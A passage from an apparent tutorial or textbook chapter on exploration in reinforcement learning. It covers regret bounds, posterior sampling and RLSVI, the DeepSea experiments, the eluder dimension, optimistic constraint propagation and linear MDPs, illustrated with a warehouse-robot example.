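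However, the regret bound contains the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root, which for the warehouse would multiply the number of episodes by more than a billion. The formula is a reliable guide to how the number of episodes grows, but 4 × 10¹² episodes may not be enough.

*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on this when transitions are the same at every step. With rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1, it proves a regret bound of order √(SAT) + S⁸A³, however long the episodes are. The first term is also the unavoidable regret in a bandit problem with S states, so in the long run, having to plan over many steps does not make the worst case harder.

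The proof involves H value functions, one for each number of steps left, and the same estimated probabilities must be accurate for all of them. Zhou and colleagues use the fact that values can only fall as fewer steps remain, so rounding the values leaves a limited number of different functions to check, however large H is.

For the warehouse, the first term gives about 4 × 10¹⁰ episodes, the same as the earlier estimate for a floor plan that never changes. The second term adds about 10⁶⁷. An older bound that grows with the logarithm of H gives about 2 × 10¹⁸, which is far better for this robot. No one yet knows whether the burn-in can be removed from the horizon-free result.

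### Acting on a random guess

A learner can also explore by choosing a plausible guess at random and acting as if it were true. This idea, called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933 and comes from bandit problems.

In posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), the learner stores a probability distribution over possible worlds, for example as the Dirichlet counts described earlier. Before each episode it draws one world, works out the best policy for it and follows that policy until the episode ends. If the learner knows little about a distant state, that state will look attractive in some of the worlds it draws, and the learner will then spend a whole episode going there.

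Randomised least-squares value iteration, or RLSVI, draws a value function instead of a world. It stores the transitions and rewards it has seen. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It adds random noise to every stored reward.
2. Starting from the last step and working backwards, it fits the value of each action to the noisy reward plus the best fitted value in the next state.
3. It takes the action with the highest fitted value throughout the episode.

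In a table, the fitted value of an entry is roughly an average over its visits, so the noise nearly cancels out after many visits but stays at full strength after one. An entry with no visits gets a random value from the prior. If the noise gives a high value to a rarely tried action four steps away, the actions leading to it get higher values too. Osband and colleagues call exploration that plans for information several steps away "deep exploration".

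For this to work, the learner must use the same noise at every stage of the backward calculation. With fresh noise each time, high and low guesses about the same action would partly cancel out, and the learner would be less likely to set off towards it.

RLSVI has a guaranteed regret of order H²√(SAT), which means about H⁴SA/ε² episodes, or 4 × 10¹⁴ for the warehouse. The episode count grows linearly with S and is a factor of H above the lower bound. But the guarantee is for the average over worlds drawn from independent Dirichlet priors, whereas the bounds for UCBVI and MVP hold in every world. For PSRL, the best bound Osband and colleagues cite from 2017 gives the same growth.

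### The DeepSea experiments

Osband and colleagues test deep exploration with DeepSea, a grid of N rows and N columns. The learner starts at the top left and moves down one row per step, going either left or right. Each move right along the diagonal gives a reward of −0.01/N. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, and the learner can reach it only by moving right at every step. The action that moves the learner right varies at random from cell to cell, so the learner can't succeed by repeating one action.

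They first consider a learner that knows all of this except the meaning of the actions and the contents of the chest. The number of episodes it needs depends on how it explores:

| Method | Expected episodes |
|---|---|
| Best possible | (N + 1)/2 |
| Optimistic | at most N |
| Randomised values | at most about 2N |
| ε-greedy or Boltzmann | about 2^N |
| Always taking the action that looks best | never |
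| Exploring only for immediate information | never |

The last two methods fail because the chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb. It is therefore worth nothing on average, and reaching it incurs a penalty. With N = 50, random actions would need about 10¹⁵ episodes to open it.

In the experiments, the learners had to work out more for themselves. On a 10-by-10 grid, over ten runs, PSRL had the lowest regret, followed by RLSVI and then UCRL2. Based on theory, learning time was expected to grow as N⁵ for RLSVI and N⁷ for UCRL2, and the measurements largely matched this. PSRL did better than its bound. Before running the experiments, Osband and colleagues sped up all three methods, for example by making UCRL2's confidence ranges a tenth as wide as its theory requires.

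This ranking doesn't show that sampling beats optimism in general. In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), PSRL learned DeepSea more slowly than optimistic methods based on the estimated variance of values. *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2021) reports that random noise and explicit bonuses performed similarly on a 10-by-10 grid. The quality of a method's uncertainty estimates may matter more than whether it turns them into a bonus or a random guess.

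Larger tests used neural networks. DQN uses a network to estimate the value of each action, usually with ε-greedy exploration. Bootstrapped DQN trains several networks on different random parts of the data, then picks one before each episode and follows it throughout. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds a second, fixed random network to each of these networks, so that their estimates continue to differ for states the learner hasn't visited. The experiments used 20 such pairs on grids from N = 5 to N = 60, with up to 500,000 episodes.

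Learning time grew roughly as N³. Going from N = 10 to N = 50 multiplies N³ by 125 and 2^N by about a trillion. Without the fixed networks, the ensemble still did much better than ε-greedy but failed on the larger grids.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) made DeepSea a standard test, with grids from 10 to 50 and 10,000 episodes. Of three common methods, only Bootstrapped DQN coped well with larger grids, and its steady progress suggested that it would also solve grids larger than 50. But in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), an ensemble of ten networks suddenly failed above a size of about 50, while a method that favours actions with uncertain outcomes solved grids up to 100. At a depth of 250, that method reached the goal in 99 of 100 runs within a million episodes.

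RLSVI has also failed on a variant of this task, described in *Exploration-Enhanced POLITEX* (2019), that never resets and gives the learner only separate indicators for row and column. As the grid grew, RLSVI settled on always moving left. Its success on the original DeepSea is therefore weak evidence that it would work without episodes or with less suitable features.

### What poor exploration looks like in a learning curve

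When an agent fails to explore, its learning curve is often flat. Osband and colleagues showed this on a task with a pole hanging from a cart. The agent receives a small penalty for each push and a reward only while the pole is upright and steady near the middle of the track. DQN with ε-greedy exploration learned to keep still, and its reward stayed at about zero however slowly the researchers reduced ε. An ensemble of 20 networks with the same architecture learned to swing the pole up and balance it.

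An agent with such a curve has learned correctly from its data, in which every push was penalised and none led to the reward. The curve is easy to mistake for slow learning or a network that is too small, so the first thing to check is whether the reward appears in the data at all.

Even a good explorer earns nothing on DeepSea until it opens the chest, so a flat start isn't proof of poor exploration. It helps to run smaller versions of the task and see how the time to the first reward grows with size. If each extra step in the required sequence roughly doubles that time, the agent is probably exploring at random. It also helps to look at individual runs, because an average can make a mix of successes and failures look like moderate performance in every run. When Osband and colleagues added noise to DeepSea's rewards and gave RLSVI too little noise of its own, some runs never opened the chest.

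### Choosing in practice

Bonus methods have the strongest guarantees when the world is small enough for a table. They may need a lot of memory, because a full table of transition probabilities has up to S²AH entries. The warehouse would need about 4 × 10¹⁸ entries, compared with 41 billion for the values alone. Storing only the transitions that have occurred would take far less memory, since the robot always moves to a nearby square.

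Bonuses are harder to combine with neural networks. A network that takes camera images as input may never receive the same image twice, so visit counts aren't useful. Some methods base the bonus on an estimate of how unfamiliar an image is, but an unfamiliar image may have nothing to do with the task. In the grid experiments of *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bonus methods scaled much worse than the ensemble even when they had exact visit counts. A network can also generalise wrongly and lower its estimate for an action the agent has never tried, which removes the optimism about that action.

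Ensembles fit more easily into existing programs, because each member is an ordinary network trained in the ordinary way. In *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration*, Osband and Van Roy (2015) note that a simple version multiplies the computation by the number of networks, but the networks can train in parallel and share some of their layers. On a DeepSea grid of size 25, the benefit of adding networks levelled off at about 20.

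The members' estimates also need to differ before they have seen much data. Osband and Van Roy give an example with two slot machines. One always pays 0.01, and the other pays 1 with a probability of 2%, so the second is twice as good on average. A learner that tries each machine once will get nothing from the second 98% of the time. If it then resamples only its own data, it will always estimate that machine's payout as zero and never try the machine again. Adding a few made-up observations to the data solves the problem, and the fixed random networks serve the same purpose in Bootstrapped DQN.

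Sometimes a much simpler change is enough. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) studies a version of ε-greedy in which the learner repeats a random action for several steps. This version does no better than ordinary ε-greedy on a DeepSea grid where the same action can have different effects on different squares. In a warehouse, however, "east" has the same effect on every square, so a robot that sometimes keeps driving in one direction will reach distant shelves much sooner than one that chooses a new direction at every step.

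## Assuming something about the values: savings in a world without chance

Good exploration brings the learning time down to roughly the number of entries in the table, but no lower. To do better, the learner has to assume something about the values, so that one observation can determine several entries at once. The savings are easiest to calculate in a deterministic system, where an action in a given state at a given step always earns the same reward and leads to the same next state, so there is no noise to average out. The starting state may still vary between episodes. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) gives simulators, game environments and robots with known physics as examples of deterministic transitions.

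We express the learner's assumption as a hypothesis class, the set of candidate value functions. For a tabula rasa learner, every table of numbers is a candidate. A learner that assumes more starts with fewer candidates, so an observation in one state can also narrow down the values in others. For now, we assume that the true function Q* is one of the candidates, which is called realisability.

### The eluder dimension

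How much a class saves depends on how many times an observation can still give the learner new information. Russo and Van Roy introduced a measure of this, the eluder dimension, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*. They explained the name with a politician who is trying to elude reporters. Everything she tells them must be new, meaning that they could not have worked it out from her earlier statements, and the question is how long she can go on before they know her position.

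For value functions, an entry is a combination of state, action and step. An entry depends on a list of other entries if any two candidates that agree on the whole list must also agree on that entry. Otherwise it is independent of the list. The eluder dimension of a class is the length of the longest sequence in which every entry is independent of the ones before it.

Suppose, for example, that every value is a weighted sum of two known features, x and y, and the learner doesn't know the weights. It makes four observations:

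| Features (x, y) | Value | Could the learner have deduced it? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | No. The weight of x is 3. |
| (4, 0) | 12 | Yes, 4 × 3 = 12. |
| (1, 1) | 5 | No. The weight of y is 2. |
| (6, 5) | 28 | Yes, 6 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 28. |

The learner can gain new information from at most two observations in any sequence. The eluder dimension is therefore 2, however many entries the world has.

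A small class can also have a large eluder dimension. Suppose that exactly one of 100 shelves holds a parcel, and that looking on that shelf is worth 1 and looking on any other is worth 0. There are only 100 candidates, but finding a shelf empty rules out only one of them. The learner may have to look on 99 shelves before it knows where the parcel is, so the eluder dimension is 99. Russo and Van Roy use an example of this kind to show why the usual measures from supervised learning don't work here. A program that only has to predict whether a randomly chosen shelf is empty can predict "empty" every time and be right 99% of the time from the start.

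The definition also assumes the worst order of observations. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, discuss functions that switch from 0 to 1 at an unknown threshold. For example, a robot might be able to climb a ramp only above a certain battery level, somewhere on a scale of 1 to 100. The robot could find this threshold in seven tests by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. But the eluder dimension is 100, because a robot that tests the levels one by one from the bottom may learn something new every time.

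*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that bounds based on this measure can therefore be too pessimistic. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari and Ayoub (2026) propose a local version of the measure that considers only candidates close to the best one.

### What each assumption is worth

Wen and Van Roy give the eluder dimension for several common assumptions. The last column of the table shows an example of each with a horizon of 100 steps.

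| Assumption about Q* | Eluder dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | SAH | Warehouse: 41 billion |
| Weighted sum of K features | at most KH | 50 features: 5,000 |
| K groups of state-action pairs, with equal values within each group | at most KH | 40,000 groups: 4 million |
| Weighted sum of only K₀ out of many features | at most 2K₀H | 5 out of 1,000 features: 1,000 |
| Linear system with quadratic cost, n state variables and m action variables | (m+n+1)(m+n)H/2 | n = 6, m = 2: 3,600 |
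| One of N listed candidates | at most N − 1 | 1,000 candidates: 999 |

A feature is any number the learner can calculate from the state and action, such as the distance to the nearest full shelf. The weights may differ from step to step, which explains the factor H. Groups are a special case, with one feature per group that equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside it. The 40,000 groups in the table would suit a warehouse where the values depended only on the robot's position and action. Bumping into a wall once would then teach the robot about all 10,240 combinations of battery level and shelves.

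In a linear system with quadratic cost, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and action variables, and the cost consists of their squares and products. Engineers use such models to control vehicles and machines. The optimal value function is also quadratic, and a quadratic function of m + n variables has (m+n+1)(m+n)/2 coefficients. With eight variables, there are 36 unknown coefficients per step. Wen and Van Roy contrast this with an earlier analysis whose regret bounds grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

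The sparse case, where only K₀ features matter, requires that, for any 2K₀ state-action pairs and any 2K₀ features, the square table of feature values has full rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. The factor of 2 is there because two candidates may use different features, so their difference can involve up to 2K₀ of them.

This condition is hard to meet. The parcel problem is sparse, since one feature per shelf is enough and only one of the 100 weights is nonzero. But each feature is zero on 99 shelves, so the condition fails and the dimension is 100 instead of 2.

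Neural networks can have a similar problem. Many are built from units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Li and colleagues show that even functions made from a single ReLU can have an eluder dimension exponentially larger than the number of input features. They also find classes with a small eluder dimension that would need exponentially many features to be written as weighted sums, so the measure covers more than linear models.

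### Optimistic constraint propagation

Wen and Van Roy designed an algorithm that takes full advantage of a low eluder dimension. It is called optimistic constraint propagation, or OCP, and it works as follows:

1. Before each episode, the learner has a set of surviving candidates, which are the value functions consistent with everything so far.
2. At each step, it finds the highest value that any surviving candidate gives to each action, and takes the action for which this value is highest.
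3. After the episode, it works out a new constraint for every step. At the last step, the value of the action is simply the reward. At an earlier step, the value lies between the reward plus the lowest value that any survivor gives to the next state, and the reward plus the highest. (The value of a state is that of its best action.)
4. It removes the candidates that violate the new constraints.

Here is a small example. In the first step of an episode, a robot turns left or right and earns nothing. In the second, it unloads at the bay it has reached and earns that bay's reward. The learner starts with three candidates:

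| Candidate | Left bay | Right bay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 |
| B (true) | 3 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

The highest possible value is 8 on the left and 6 on the right, so the robot turns left. It earns 3, which rules out A and C. The first step also constrains the value of turning left to between 3 and 8, but this rules out no candidates. In the second episode only B remains, so the robot knows that the right bay is worth 6 before ever visiting it. It turns right and earns 6. The robot had one suboptimal episode. The eluder dimension is also 1, because the value of either bay identifies the candidate.

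### Why the mistakes run out

Wen and Van Roy prove that, under realisability, the number of suboptimal episodes is never larger than the eluder dimension.

The proof first shows that the learner never removes Q*. Each new constraint comes from the Bellman equation, with the highest and lowest surviving values in place of the true value of the next state. As long as Q* has not been removed, its value for the next state lies between these two limits, so Q* satisfies the new constraint.

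Next, suppose all surviving candidates agree on a list of entries. Since Q* is one of the survivors, the learner knows the true values of these entries and of any entry that depends on the list. If the learner chooses an action with such an entry, the action must be optimal. The learner chose it because its highest possible value, which is also its true value, was at least as high as that of every other action, and no action's true value can exceed its highest possible value.

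If every entry along an episode's route depends on the list, every action in the episode was optimal. Otherwise, the learner gains one entry, in the same way as the optimistic learner with a table. It already knew the value of everything after the last independent entry on the route, so the upper and lower limits for that entry coincide and the entry joins the list.

Every entry on the list was independent of the earlier ones when it joined, so the list cannot be longer than the eluder dimension. Each episode is either optimal or lowers the dimension of what remains to be learned by at least one. In a table, where no value depends on any other, this gives the earlier limit of SAH suboptimal episodes.

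The regret also has a fixed limit, however long the learner goes on. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the learner can lose at most 500,000 units of reward over 5,000 suboptimal episodes of 100 steps. But the theorem doesn't restrict when these episodes occur, so the robot may still make a mistake if it starts in an unfamiliar place after a million episodes.

No algorithm can improve on this limit for every class. To prove it, Wen and Van Roy imagine an adversary who sets the rewards after seeing the learner's actions. There are K forks, each with a left and a right branch. The learner knows that the two branches at a fork have opposite values, but not which one is good. Each of the first K episodes starts at a new fork. Whichever branch the learner takes, the adversary sets that branch's reward to −1 per step and the other's to +1. This never contradicts what the learner has seen, because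 its earlier episodes were at other forks. There is one unknown number per fork, so the eluder dimension is K, and the learner makes K mistakes, each of which loses 2H in reward.

Once the adversary has set all the rewards, the world is an ordinary fixed one. A learner that makes the same choices in it will make the same K mistakes. A learner that tosses a coin at each fork would still make K/2 mistakes on average.

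### What the robot gains

With 50 exact features, the warehouse robot's limit falls from 41 billion suboptimal episodes to 5,000. At one step per second, those episodes would take about six days instead of about 130,000 years. The limit no longer depends on the number of states, so an eleventh shelf would not raise it as long as 50 features were still enough.

"Exact" is a strong requirement, because at every step of the episode some weighted sum of the 50 features has to give the right value for all 409.6 million state-action pairs. The learner finds the weights, but someone has to supply the features.

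OCP has to search for the highest and lowest values among all surviving candidates, which can be intractable for a general class. With features, each search is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The robot also needs to store only the constraints that lower the dimension, so it never needs more than 5,000.

Wen and Van Roy tested OCP with exact features on the chain described earlier, where the learner has to move right at every step to earn a reward. They used 50 states, 50 steps per episode and between 2 and 20 features per step. One feature was Q*, another was constant, and the rest were random numbers. With 20 features, OCP took about 900 episodes to learn to reach the end, close to the theoretical limit of 20 × 50 = 1,000. Regret grew in proportion to the number of features.

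The comparison algorithm, least-squares value iteration (LSVI), is RLSVI without the random noise. With ε-greedy or Boltzmann exploration, LSVI would need an average of 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes to reach the end once.

Most of this advantage comes from optimism. An optimistic learner using a table would have at most 50 × 2 × 50 = 5,000 suboptimal episodes on the same chain, so the 20 features lower the limit by a factor of five. Including Q* among the features also guarantees realisability, so the experiment can't show how well OCP works when the features are only roughly right.

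### When the assumption is slightly wrong

Generalisation can undermine optimism if the assumption behind it is false. Suppose a robot can choose between routes A, B and C, which are worth 3, 6 and 4. The designer has put A and B in the same group, so the robot assumes that they have the same value. It tries A, earns 3 and lowers its estimate for both. Then it tries C, earns 4 and keeps choosing C. It never tries B, so it never gets the observation that would correct the mistake.

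A tabular learner would not have this problem, because its estimate for B would stay high until it had tried B. Even trying B first might not help the grouped learner, because A and B would then look equally good, and the first time it took A, the estimate for both would fall to 3. When constraints contradict each other, OCP gives priority to the one with the lowest upper limit, so the estimate never recovers. This rule makes sense in general, because the high upper limits from early episodes often reflect only what the learner hadn't yet seen.

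How much damage this can do depends on the misspecification ρ, the distance between Q* and the nearest candidate. A candidate's distance from Q* is its largest error over all entries. In the example with three routes, ρ is 1.5, since the best single value for A and B is 4.5.

For grouped states, Wen and Van Roy prove that OCP loses more than 2ρH(H+1) in at most KH episodes, where K is the number of groups per step. The loss threshold comes from errors that build up as the learner works backwards. Two entries in the same group can differ by up to 2ρ, so using one value for both can cause an error of that size. The estimate one step earlier builds on this value and can add another 2ρ, so with n steps left the estimate may be wrong by 2ρn. The learner may overrate the action it takes and underrate the best one by 2ρn each, and so lose 4ρn by its choice. Adding this up from n = 1 to n = H gives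 2ρH(H+1).

For the robot, with H = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the guaranteed loss is

2 × 0.01 × 100 × 101 = 202.

This is more than the 100 units of reward that an episode can contain, so the guarantee does not rule out any possible loss. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, ρ would have to be about 0.0005, so even an error of 0.01 is too large, although it is small compared with values of up to 100.

The bound is much better when the learner learns nothing new from an episode, because the episode's constraints all follow from earlier ones. The loss is then at most 6ρH, or 6 units for the robot. In such an episode, the reward the robot collects equals its optimistic estimate at the start. That estimate is within 2ρH of the true value of the first action, and the first action is at most 4ρH worse than the best one.

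If every episode starts in the same state, one episode of this kind guarantees that all later ones are equally good, because the learner's estimates haven't changed. This guarantee doesn't hold for the warehouse robot, which starts in random states. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, point out that OCP may never settle on a fixed policy.

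Their own algorithm, an optimistic form of Q-learning, limits the long-run loss per episode to about H times the largest difference within a group, up to a constant factor. It doesn't have to settle on a policy first, and it also works when outcomes are random. But its bound allows for far more learning, about 5 billion episodes with 50 groups per step and ε = 10, leaving out constants and logarithms.

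The same groups of states can thus lead to very different losses under different algorithms, as *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) also found. Approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy, can lose an amount per step that grows with the horizon. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, avoid this growth with the same groups.

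### How many groups to use

More groups make the error smaller but take longer to learn. Wen and Van Roy suggest choosing the number that minimises the bound on regret. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss over N episodes is at most

KH² + 2ρH(H+1)N

where the first term is the cost of learning and the second is the cost of the remaining error.

Suppose the designer could group the robot's state-action pairs perfectly, so that K groups divide the range of values from 0 to 100 into equal slices. The error ρ would be 50/K. For 100 million episodes, the best choice is about 100,000 groups per step, and each of the two terms comes to about 10 units per episode. For 10 billion episodes, it is worth using a million groups, and each term falls to about 1 unit.

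Real groups will be less accurate, because nobody can sort state-action pairs by value before knowing the values. Wen and Van Roy note that the best number of groups may or may not grow with the number of states, depending on how well the designer can use prior knowledge to form the groups.

Their second experiment tests OCP with imperfect groups. The task is to balance a pole on a cart for up to an hour by pushing left, pushing right or doing nothing every tenth of a second. Wen and Van Roy divided the pole's angle and its angular velocity into 31 intervals each, which makes 961 groups of states, plus one for a fallen pole. With three actions, there are 2,886 groups of state-action pairs. OCP and LSVI used the same groups and each had 1,000 episodes to learn.

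With the best of three exploration rates, LSVI kept the pole up for less than two hours over the 1,000 episodes, an average of less than 7.2 seconds per episode. OCP did better by orders of magnitude. It also did much better than LSVI when Wen and Van Roy added random disturbances of up to 2.5 newtons to pushes of 50 newtons, although both methods did worse than before.

The theorem can't explain this success. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so 2ρH(H+1) is about 2.6 billion times ρ. The groups would have to be accurate to about a millionth of a step of balancing time before the bound guaranteed anything useful. OCP can evidently do much better than its worst case, but it was compared with a weak baseline, LSVI with ε-greedy exploration. Another method that explores well might have done just as well with the same groups.

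### Errors in other classes, and random rewards

The theorem for imperfect classes covers only groups, and Wen and Van Roy left the general case open. Du, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems*, solved it for worlds with a fixed starting state. Their algorithm finds an optimal policy in a number of episodes proportional to the eluder dimension, provided that

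smallest gap ≥ 6√2 × √(eluder dimension) × ρ

where the smallest gap is the least that any wrong action costs, in any state.

The algorithm predicts the value of each action from the values it already knows. If a prediction isn't reliable enough, it takes the action and works out the value of the next state in the same way. Predictions don't have to be perfect, because an error smaller than half the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions can't make a wrong action look best.

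With 50 features and an eluder dimension of 5,000, the condition requires a gap of about 600ρ, ignoring logarithms. For ρ = 0.01, every mistake would have to lose at least 6 units. The warehouse robot can usually undo a wrong move by going back, which wastes two steps and loses at most 2 units, so ρ would have to be no more than about 0.003 to meet the condition. Du and colleagues also show that a much weaker condition would not suffice in general, because with larger errors some worlds require exponentially many episodes.

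Another weakness of OCP is that it treats every observed reward as exact. Wu, Sekhari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* that it fails to converge when rewards are random. Suppose the last action of an episode gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first time the reward is 0, a tabular version of OCP records 0 as the action's exact value. Later rewards of 1 cannot raise the estimate, because OCP gives priority to the lowest upper limit.

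The method of Wu and colleagues can handle random rewards as long as the transitions are deterministic. It fits the weights by least squares and encourages exploration by adding random noise only to combinations of weights that the data don't determine. Noise added to other combinations could grow exponentially over the steps of an episode.

The method also requires more than realisability. It assumes linear Bellman completeness, which means that if we take any weighted sum of the features and compute the values one step further back, the result is another weighted sum of the features. For 50 features and ε = 10, the regret bound gives about 6 × 10¹⁰ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is about 65 times fewer than the estimate for a table with random outcomes, but 12 million times more than OCP's limit for exact rewards.

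The method of Wu and colleagues also has to search over all possible feature values, which can be hard in a large world. The algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues avoids this search. It only needs a way to find the best action in a given state, which is easy when there are four actions. It first finds a small set of policies that together cover all the relevant combinations of features. Then it estimates the average rewards from repeated visits and plans as if these estimates were exact. The planning relies on deterministic transitions, because random ones would add noise when the learner fits the value of the next state.

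## Which assumptions still work when outcomes are random

In a deterministic world, a learner can treat each observation as an equation and deduce other values from it. When outcomes are random, each observation is only a sample, so the learner has to average over many. In a large world it may never visit the same state twice, so it has to average over different states, which works only if those states are related in the way the learner assumes.

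Realisability alone is no longer enough in general, but several stronger assumptions are. The table lists four of them, with the quantity that replaces the number of states under each.

| Assumption | What must be true | What replaces the number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Linear MDP | Rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features | d |
| Bellman completeness | Working one step back from any candidate gives another candidate | d, or the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the number of candidates |
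| Rich observations | A few hidden states produce everything the learner sees | The number of hidden states and the logarithm of the number of candidates |
| Factored MDP | Each variable depends on only a few others | The number of parameters in the separate parts |

### Linear transitions and rewards

In a linear MDP, the designer supplies d features φ₁, …, φ_d of each state and action, and the world obeys

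P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′)

r(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) θ₁ + … + φ_d(s, a) θ_d

where P is the probability of moving to s′. The learner knows the features but not the μ's and θ's.

An online shop might fit this description. Suppose its customers fall into 50 groups, and it knows how each advert changes the chance that the next visitor comes from each group. Those 50 chances are the features. The shop still has to learn how the members of each group behave and what they spend.

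The μ's can contain an unlimited number of unknowns, since each is a distribution over all states. But the learner only needs the average value of the next state, which is a weighted sum of the features, with one unknown weight per feature. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this in an algorithm called LSVI-UCB. The algorithm fits the weights by least squares, working backwards as RLSVI does, but explores with a bonus instead of random noise. The bonus for each estimate is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over past visits at that step and β is a constant.

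The quantity 1/(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) works like a number of visits. Suppose there are two features, and the learner has tried actions with features (1, 0) 100 times and actions with features (0, 1) four times. For an untried action with features (0.6, 0.8), the effective number of visits is 1/(0.36/100 + 0.64/4), or about 6, ignoring a small correction term. The learner gives this action about the same bonus as one it has tried six times. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the formula counts visits, as in a table.

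The regret of LSVI-UCB over K episodes is at most of order √(d³H⁴K), regardless of the number of states and actions. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) reduced this bound by a factor of √d. Its algorithm, ELEANOR, chooses optimistic weights for all the steps in one joint optimisation instead of adding bonuses. The paper leaves open whether ELEANOR can run in a reasonable time.

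He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, then gave an efficient algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, whose bound matches the known lower bound in its main term. Giving less weight to observations with noisier outcomes removes a factor of √H from the bound. Analysing the optimal value function separately from the error in the current estimate removes another √d, because the optimal function never changes and so the proof doesn't have to cover every estimate the algorithm might have produced.

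The table shows these bounds for the warehouse robot with d = 50, H = 100 and ε = 10, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Regret over K episodes | Episodes for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB | √(d³H⁴K) | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| ELEANOR | dH²√K | 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| LSVI-UCB++ | d√(H³K) + d⁷H⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁷ + 8 × 10²⁶ |

The sharpest rate, d²H³/ε², is only the first term of the bound for LSVI-UCB++. It gives 25 million episodes, about 160,000 times fewer than the 4 × 10¹² for a table, which would take about 80 years at one step per second. But the second term is larger until the number of episodes, K, reaches about 2 × 10⁴⁶, so the bound doesn't guarantee that 25 million are enough. Of the two algorithms known to run efficiently, the older one has the better guarantee for this robot, and that guarantee requires only about 30 times fewer episodes than the table.

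More recent work assumes that every wrong action loses at least some amount Δ. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) proves that the expected regret of LSVI-UCB++ is then at most of order d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first term improves on the worst-case rate only if the permitted error ε is smaller than Δ. The second term still amounts to about 10¹⁹ episodes for the robot.

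They also show that d²H³/Δ is unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms that keep using this kind of bonus. For algorithms in general, their lower bound is dH³ log K/Δ. A different way of exploring might therefore save up to a factor of d, which is 50 for the robot.

### Whether the warehouse is a linear MDP

The calculation above wrongly assumes that 50 features can describe the robot's transitions. When moves end on different squares, their next-state distributions have no states in common, so none is a weighted sum of the others. The robot can end on any of 10,000 squares, so the model needs at least 10,000 features. If the battery and shelves also change without any randomness, the model needs nearly as many features as there are states.

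With 10,000 features, the sharpest linear rate gives 10¹² episodes, only four times fewer than a table needs. Above about 20,000 features, a table needs fewer episodes, because the number grows with S × A for a table and with d² for the linear rate. For LSVI-UCB, the break-even point is only about 160 features.

The 50 features from the deterministic setting only had to describe Q*. Describing how every state leads to every other is a much stronger requirement. It suits worlds where an action shifts the odds between a few broad outcomes better than worlds where things move from place to place.

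The requirement is also sensitive to small errors. If the transition probabilities and rewards are only within ζ of linear, Jin and colleagues prove an additional loss per episode of order ζdH², which is 500,000ζ for the robot. To keep this below 10, ζ must be below 0.00002. (For transitions, ζ is the largest error in the probability of any set of next states.)

Steier suggests a test that needs no knowledge of the true model. The designer collects data with a random policy, fits value functions to part of it, and uses the rest to measure how far the fitted values violate the Bellman equation. If the violations grow with the horizon, the features are not good enough.

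### Bellman completeness

The proof for LSVI-UCB works under a weaker assumption than a linear MDP. As Jin and colleagues note, the transitions only have to look linear when applied to the value functions that the algorithm uses. Bellman completeness is a condition of this kind, since it only requires that working one step back from any function in the class gives another function in the class.

This must hold for every function, not just Q*, because the learner works backwards from an estimate rather than from Q* itself. Golowich and Moitra (2024) explain in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* that without completeness, the estimates of least-squares value iteration can diverge wildly.

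In a two-state example, state x has a single feature equal to 1, and state y has the same feature equal to 2. The learner estimates each state's value as w times its feature. Both states lead to y and there are no rewards, so the true values are zero. Setting w = 0 represents them exactly, so realisability holds.

Suppose noise has left a small positive w at some step. One step earlier, the target value is 2w in both states, because both lead to y. No single weight can fit both targets, since the estimate for y is always twice the estimate for x. With equal amounts of data from both states, the best-fitting weight is 1.2w. The error therefore grows by 20% with every step back, and after 100 steps it is about 80 million times as large. More data reduces the initial error but doesn't change how fast it grows.

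Here a constant feature would help, because the learner could then give both states the same value. But in other worlds, adding a feature causes the problem. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* points out that adding a single function to a complete class may make it incomplete, even though learning with the larger class should not be much harder.

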